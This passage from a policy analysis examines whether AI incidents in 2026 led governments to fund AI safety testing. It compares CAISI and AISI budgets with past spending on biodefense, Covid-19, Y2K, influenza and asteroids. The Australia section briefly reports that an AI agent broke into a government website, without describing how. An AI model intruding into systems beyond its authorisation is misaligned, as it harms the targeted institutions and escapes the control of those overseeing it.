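The House bill's paragraph on NIST doesn't mention CAISI, but the center's 2026 limit wasn't in the text of the law either. The House committee may have planned to give CAISI more money. If the $20 million ceiling on H.R. 9363 came from the spring spending bill, the committee had decided to double CAISI's funding before the July attack, while cutting NIST's overall budget. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the committee approved the bill in May, with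 every Democrat opposed.

Senators had more time to react. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), on November 12, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But the first page still gives "June" as the month of introduction, which suggests that staff had begun writing it before July.

The committee didn't present the draft as a response to AI incidents. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* mentions AI once in its opening summary, in a list of research fields that would improve American competitiveness. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists three "key takeaways", none of them about AI. CAISI's budget is too small to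 expect in a summary of an $81.1 billion bill, so these omissions don't show that senators refused it more money. But they suggest that AI testing was not something the committee wanted to advertise, even nine days after an election in which AI had been a prominent issue.

The same draft includes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced technology. That is more than 40 times CAISI's budget. The bureau has many other duties, but the amount shows that senators were willing to spend heavily to keep technology from foreign adversaries.

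Neither bill could have helped CAISI by November. The House and Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, and until then agencies usually operate under a stopgap law at about the previous year's level. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law on January 23, almost four months late, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as it did when it passed Covid-19 funding in March 2020, but it did not treat the AI incidents as one.

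### CAISI in late 2026

By November CAISI had leadership and publishing problems as well as a small budget. The director who replaced Collin Burns had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center was still not publishing its research. In August members of Congress had begun to ask why, and by then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

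Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees might change or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

These problems would limit what a larger budget could achieve. Specialists with better-paid offers elsewhere might hesitate to join a center that has lost two directors in a year and can't publish their work.

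The Trump administration responded to the incidents mostly with measures that cost little. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply. He also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from outside advisers. The Associated Press links a series of Trump's policy changes to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who had warned about the dangers of AI, so the engineer's warning may have influenced the White House as much as the attacks did.

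More than two dozen House members from both parties also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues report. The caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to investigate AI malfunctions. Other members of Congress wrote bills to regulate frontier developers, but none had become law by early December. A caucus or a bill can lead to an appropriation later, but neither funds testing itself.

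### Australia's budget

Australia is a possible third case because an AI agent broke into one of its government's websites. Its 2026 budget provided A$89 million to continue the national cybersecurity strategy. A commentator quoted by IT Brief Australia (2026) complained that sustaining existing programs "is not the same as matching the threat".

That budget came before the public knew of the intrusion, so it isn't evidence of how Australia responded. Australian governments usually present their budgets in May, so the first regular budget after the disclosure should come in 2027. A large increase for the country's AI Safety Institute would support the view that incidents lead to funding. If there is no increase, that would be stronger evidence against this view than the American case, because the victim of the intrusion was the government that sets the budget.

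### Comparing Britain and the United States

Comparing British and American budgets can't show how the AI incidents of 2026 affected spending. Researchers often measure an event's effect by comparing a place that experienced it with a similar place that did not, but both governments knew about the same incidents. If AISI's budget rises by £40 million a year while CAISI's stays the same, the gap reflects differences between the two governments, not the effect of the incidents.

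A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its Budget, while American spending needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. British ministers praised their testing institute, AISI, and wanted it to do more, while the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing. AISI was also much larger than CAISI, so ministers could readily put new money into it.

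One visible AI incident is not always enough to make a government pay for testing. The Hugging Face attack involved American companies, and the president's science adviser and the main Republican sponsor of CAISI's bill both responded by calling for more resources, but four months later CAISI's budget had not changed. An incident is not always necessary either, since Britain announced its £100 million taskforce in 2023 without one.

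The clearest way to judge later decisions is to compare them with what each government had planned before July 2026. The plan for AISI was £60 million a year, so all of the £120 million is a change. The White House had already requested $27 million for CAISI. If Congress approves that amount for 2027, it will nearly triple the center's budget, but only to the level the administration proposed before the Hugging Face attack.

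## How emergencies changed spending on other hazards

It is too early to know whether the money Britain promised after the AI incidents of 2026 will last, but older hazards have longer records. US spending on defense against biological weapons almost quadrupled in the year after the anthrax letters of 2001 and was still high a decade later. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet by 2025 the main federal grant for preparing state health departments for emergencies had grown more slowly than prices. In three other cases, governments spent money before the hazard had hurt anyone in their own country.

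### Focusing events and sudden budget changes

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In Kingdon's theory, a problem, a proposed solution and political support usually develop separately, and policy changes in the short periods when all three come together. A government that has no workable bill ready when a disaster happens may miss the opportunity.

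Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test in 1997 by defining a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack fits this definition fairly well, but a gradual improvement in AI models' ability to help build weapons does not.

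Birkland called these "potential focusing events" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of them change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate. Attention does not guarantee new policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because opposing groups fill the debate with rival explanations. It also cites research suggesting that a single event tends not to be enough, and that policy changes after experience has accumulated.

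The other main theory, punctuated equilibrium, comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Officials can attend to only a few issues at once, and institutions resist change, so most budgets barely move for years and then jump. A disaster can cause the jump, but so can a court ruling or a change in how people see an issue. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports this pattern in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential.

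| | Focusing events | Punctuated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| When money comes | Soon after visible harm, if a solution is ready | At unpredictable times, with or without a disaster |
| How much | No specific amount | Usually little change, occasionally a jump out of proportion to the problem |
| How long it lasts | Attention fades quickly, but new laws and agencies can outlast it | The new level tends to persist until another jump |

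*Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) examined 3,581 yearly changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2009. It treated the top 5% and the bottom 5% as sudden changes. Such changes were no more common in a new president's first budget than in later ones. Disaster relief and insurance had 26, 11 increases and 15 cuts, while Social Security had none.

Spending on health research and training also had no unusually fast changes. Yet the National Institutes of Health, which accounts for most of that category, increased its biodefense research from $53 million in 2001 to $1.8 billion in 2004. In such a broad category, a small program can grow more than thirtyfold without changing the total unusually fast. An increase in funding for AI testing would be equally hard to see in these statistics.

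### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians may wait for a disaster before acting because voters reward them for helping afterward. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using data from 3,141 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined election results with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and emergency planning.

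Their main equation was, in simplified form,

vote share = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Vote share is the percentage won by the president's party. Damage and both kinds of spending are expressed as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings, so the equation measures whether the party did better than usual in counties that received more money than usual.

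Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. That is discouraging for AI testing, which gives individuals no direct payments.

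Healy and Malhotra then estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million and damage per cycle averaged $47 billion, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. They put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar when they included later years, assuming a 4% interest rate and that the projects lose 6% of their value annually.

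The $15 estimate is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle benefit. The estimate is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, so the next project might achieve less. Even so, the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief but no significant increase in preparedness money.

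Later research suggests that voters do want prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for reelection. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

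Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 9 of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put on the ballot (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot. The sample is small, and supporters may have timed some votes to follow a disaster.

Both findings can be true. The survey told people what each governor had done, but real voters may never hear about a strengthened levee, while relief gets television coverage. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A legislator who funds AI testing may therefore have to publicize it to get any credit.

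Support for prevention may weaken as a disaster recedes. Gilens and colleagues found in a 2023 follow-up survey that support for more prevention spending had fallen 6.6 points on a 100-point scale since 2021, while support for more relief spending had fallen 3 points. Most respondents still put prevention first.

### Money that followed harm

The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed 5 (Hughes and Gerberding, *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, 2002). The first case came to light in early October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, traces how the budget changed.

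| Fiscal year | US biodefense funding, excluding Project BioShield |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.33 billion |
| 2002 | $4.97 billion |
| 2003 | $5.60 billion |
| 2004 | $6.32 billion |
| 2005 | $7.04 billion |
| 2006 | $6.72 billion |
| 2007 (estimate) | $6.22 billion |

Project BioShield, a separate program for buying vaccines and drugs, received another $3.35 billion in 2004 and 2005. The White House (2002) described its $5.9 billion request for 2003 as a 319% increase, which implies a baseline of $1.4 billion. That baseline apparently left out the emergency money Congress had already added for 2002.

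The effect of the anthrax letters cannot be separated from that of September 11. Some of the growth in biodefense spending also had earlier causes. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* recounts that President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for a national stockpile and better defenses. But biodefense remained a minor issue until the attacks.

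The increase in biodefense spending lasted. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) uses a narrower definition that covers only civilian programs, and reports spending of $5.84 billion in 2006 and an estimated $5.86 billion in 2013. Prices rose by about 16% in that time, so the budget lost roughly an eighth of its buying power but remained several times larger than before the attacks. This fits punctuated equilibrium better than the simple view that funding disappears when public attention fades.

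One reason may be that the money served many purposes. Sell and Watson classified 88% of the proposed 2014 budget as going to programs with goals beyond biodefense, including research on ordinary infectious diseases, so these programs had supporters who weren't thinking about terrorism. Watson and Watson (2017) report in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that Presidents Bush and Obama and leaders of both parties in Congress backed the effort.

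The total stayed stable, but funding for local preparedness fell. The proposed 2014 budget for helping state and local health departments was $658 million, 30% less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the budget for preparing hospitals fell consistently between 2003 and 2018. The country therefore entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a large biodefense budget but less money for the health departments and hospitals that would have to respond.

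Covid-19 is a much weaker example of emergency funding that lasted. Congress approved trillions of dollars for relief, but it did not fund the $65 billion, seven-to-ten-year pandemic preparedness plan that the Biden administration proposed in September 2021. The main preparedness grant to state health departments rose 9%, from $675 million in 2019 to $735 million in 2025, while prices rose by about a quarter.

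The regular annual budget of BARDA, the agency that develops vaccines and drugs for health emergencies, grew faster, from about $560 million in 2019 to about $1 billion in 2024. In August 2025, however, the administration began winding down 22 BARDA projects worth almost $500 million. The projects were based on mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used US Covid-19 vaccines.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was a poor fit for focusing-event theory because it spread over months, experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm was not confined to one area. Covid-19 dominated the news and Congress, but by early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues saw little of the learning that can follow a disaster. *Which roads lead to access?* describes "cycles of panic and neglect" in research funding for emerging diseases, in which money rises during an outbreak and then falls rapidly.

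The number of deaths doesn't determine how much preparedness money follows. The budget grew fourfold after anthrax killed five people, but the state preparedness grant was smaller in real terms after Covid-19 killed more than a million. The anthrax letters were a deliberate attack, which may have helped both parties agree on a response. Covid-19 policy divided the parties, and the cost of relief may have made legislators less willing to spend more.

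### Money that came first

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would have treated 2000 as 1900. US federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion finding and fixing the problem, including $3.35 billion in emergency money that Congress approved in October 1998. In early 1997, the government had estimated the cost at $2.3 billion. The spending ended soon after the deadline because the work was finished.

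Few important systems failed on January 1, 2000. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. Defenders replied that those countries benefited from software that companies had already repaired for customers elsewhere. Politicians get little credit for prevention because successful prevention and an exaggerated threat can look the same.

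The US pandemic influenza plan followed an outbreak of bird flu abroad. By November 2005 the H5N1 strain had killed about 60 people in Asia and none in the United States. It did not spread easily between people, but scientists feared that mutations might allow it to. President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mostly for vaccines and antiviral drugs. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion in June 2006.

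Hurricane Katrina may also have helped. Bush announced the plan two months after it, when the government was under heavy criticism for being unprepared. Most of the money was a one-time addition, and when a different strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, Congress had to approve about $7.7 billion more. Most of the vaccine arrived after the main autumn wave had peaked, although factories and methods that the earlier money supported were useful later.

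Spending on asteroid detection grew on a much smaller scale. NASA spent about $4 million on it in 2009 and about $20 million in 2012. In February 2013 an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured around 1,500 people. The budget reached $40 million in 2014 and $150 million in 2019, when much of it went to the mission that later changed an asteroid's path.

The fivefold increase before Chelyabinsk could not have been a response to it. The explosion may have contributed to the later increases, but it is hard to say how much because NASA was already planning new asteroid work. An earlier warning came in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as wide as Earth. Four years later NASA agreed with Congress on a goal of finding 90% of the largest nearby asteroids within a decade.

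### What the early cases had in common

Several features could explain why governments paid early for these hazards. One way to test these explanations is to check whether neglected hazards had the same features. In 2004, for example, federal and state officials simulated a hurricane that flooded New Orleans, but the city's flood protection did not increase much before Katrina. The entries below are rough judgments.

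| Hazard | Fixed date | Measurable threat | Near miss or warning elsewhere | Trusted expert report | Agency with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money came early** | | | | | |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic influenza, 2005 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Little money came early** | | | | | |
| Bioterrorism before 2001 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
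| New Orleans flooding before 2005 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pandemics in the years before 2020 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these hazards, only the Year 2000 problem had a fixed date. A deadline is a powerful reason to act because work postponed past it comes too late. Legislators also know when they can stop paying. But governments acted early on influenza and asteroids without a deadline.

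Expert reports and warnings from elsewhere don't distinguish the two groups. They may be necessary, but they clearly aren't enough. For example, scientists gave Congress a detailed proposal for an asteroid survey in 1992, but the program was still getting only about $4 million a year when it began to grow nearly two decades later.

Having an agency with a plan is a somewhat better explanation, although the United States also had pandemic plans before 2020. Low cost may matter too. The first large increase for asteroid detection was only about $16 million a year, which NASA could request without a major fight in Congress. But low cost can't explain the $6.1 billion for influenza.

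Six well-known cases can't settle the matter, and choosing different ones could change the result. People remember disasters that governments failed to prevent more easily than hazards that received money and never caused trouble. It is also easy to find a trusted report or a determined official when looking back at a successful program. A fairer test would take every serious hazard that experts had identified by, say, 1995, record its features without looking at what happened next, and check which ones received money before they caused any harm.

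AI most closely resembles influenza in 2005. A catastrophe has no fixed date, testers can measure some dangerous abilities but not its overall probability, and there have been several near misses. CAISI also has supporters with a costed plan. The influenza case suggests that this combination can produce a large sum quickly, but not necessarily a permanent budget.

### Whether emergency money is well spent

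After an emergency, an agency may receive more money than it can use well. Legislators want to act before attention fades, and the agency may have to spend a budget several times its usual size with the same staff. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters just increase funding for existing programs, without any review of whether those programs work.

Political favoritism is another problem. Healy and Malhotra found that counties received about 1.8% more disaster relief for each additional percentage point of their previous vote that went to the president's party, but found no significant effect on preparedness money. Spending in a hurry also attracts fraud. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that criminals took $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment programs during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those programs had to pay millions of people quickly, so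 they are a better guide to the risks of relief than to those of research grants.

Biodefense is a closer comparison. In 2004 Project BioShield gave an $877 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine to VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a product to market. The government canceled the contract two years later after VaxGen missed a deadline. Most of the money was due only on delivery, so the government's main loss was time. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* says BioShield's success is debated, but credits it with adding 11 products to the national emergency stockpile.

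The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also questioned the balance of spending. Less than 2% of the $48 billion spent or requested from 2001 to 2008 was for stopping people from developing or acquiring biological weapons. About $1.9 billion was for high-security laboratories, including at least 20 new ones, although research on defenses can help someone make a weapon. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters. A National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, but the case showed that laboratories could themselves be a risk.

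More than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter in 2005 complaining that biodefense was drawing money away from research on more common diseases. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID 2005) denied this, replying that its biodefense money was additional and that its other funding had grown by more than 50% since 2000. These figures are evidence against direct cuts, but they can't show what Congress would have funded without the biodefense program.

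Short-lived funding can also be wasteful even if every purchase is sensible. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a "brief surge" of spending on US public health laboratories after 2001, when many of them bought equipment, hired staff and began to operate around the clock. Equipment may last for years after the money stops, but laboratories need continued funding to pay their staff.

A common argument is that legislators and agencies can prepare before an emergency. At a U.S. Senate hearing soon after the first anthrax case, Senator Edward Kennedy said that he and Senator Bill Frist had been working on bioterrorism for three years. They had passed a law in November 2000 and had just proposed a fivefold increase in funding, to $1.4 billion. Congress therefore had programs ready to fund when it approved a $2.9 billion package that winter.

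Covid-19 vaccines are stronger evidence that preparation helps. Government scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to stabilize the protein that the vaccines would target. Moderna's vaccine entered its first human trial about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Emergency money then paid for large trials and for factories that began production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Without the earlier research, the same money would probably have bought less or taken longer to produce results.

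Spending planned before an emergency can still be wasteful. A plan written years earlier may fit the last emergency better than the new one, and an agency can use a crisis to revive proposals that legislators had good reasons to reject. BioShield, which Congress passed almost three years after the anthrax letters, shows that waiting does not guarantee a good program either.

The closest precedent for a levy on an industry is the US tax on oil for cleaning up spills. In 1986 Congress created a cleanup fund but made the tax conditional on a separate liability law, which it then failed to pass. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Oil companies began paying 5 cents a barrel in January 1990, and the liability law followed that August. The existing fund probably helped Congress move quickly. But the tax expired at the end of 1994 and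 did not resume until 2006.
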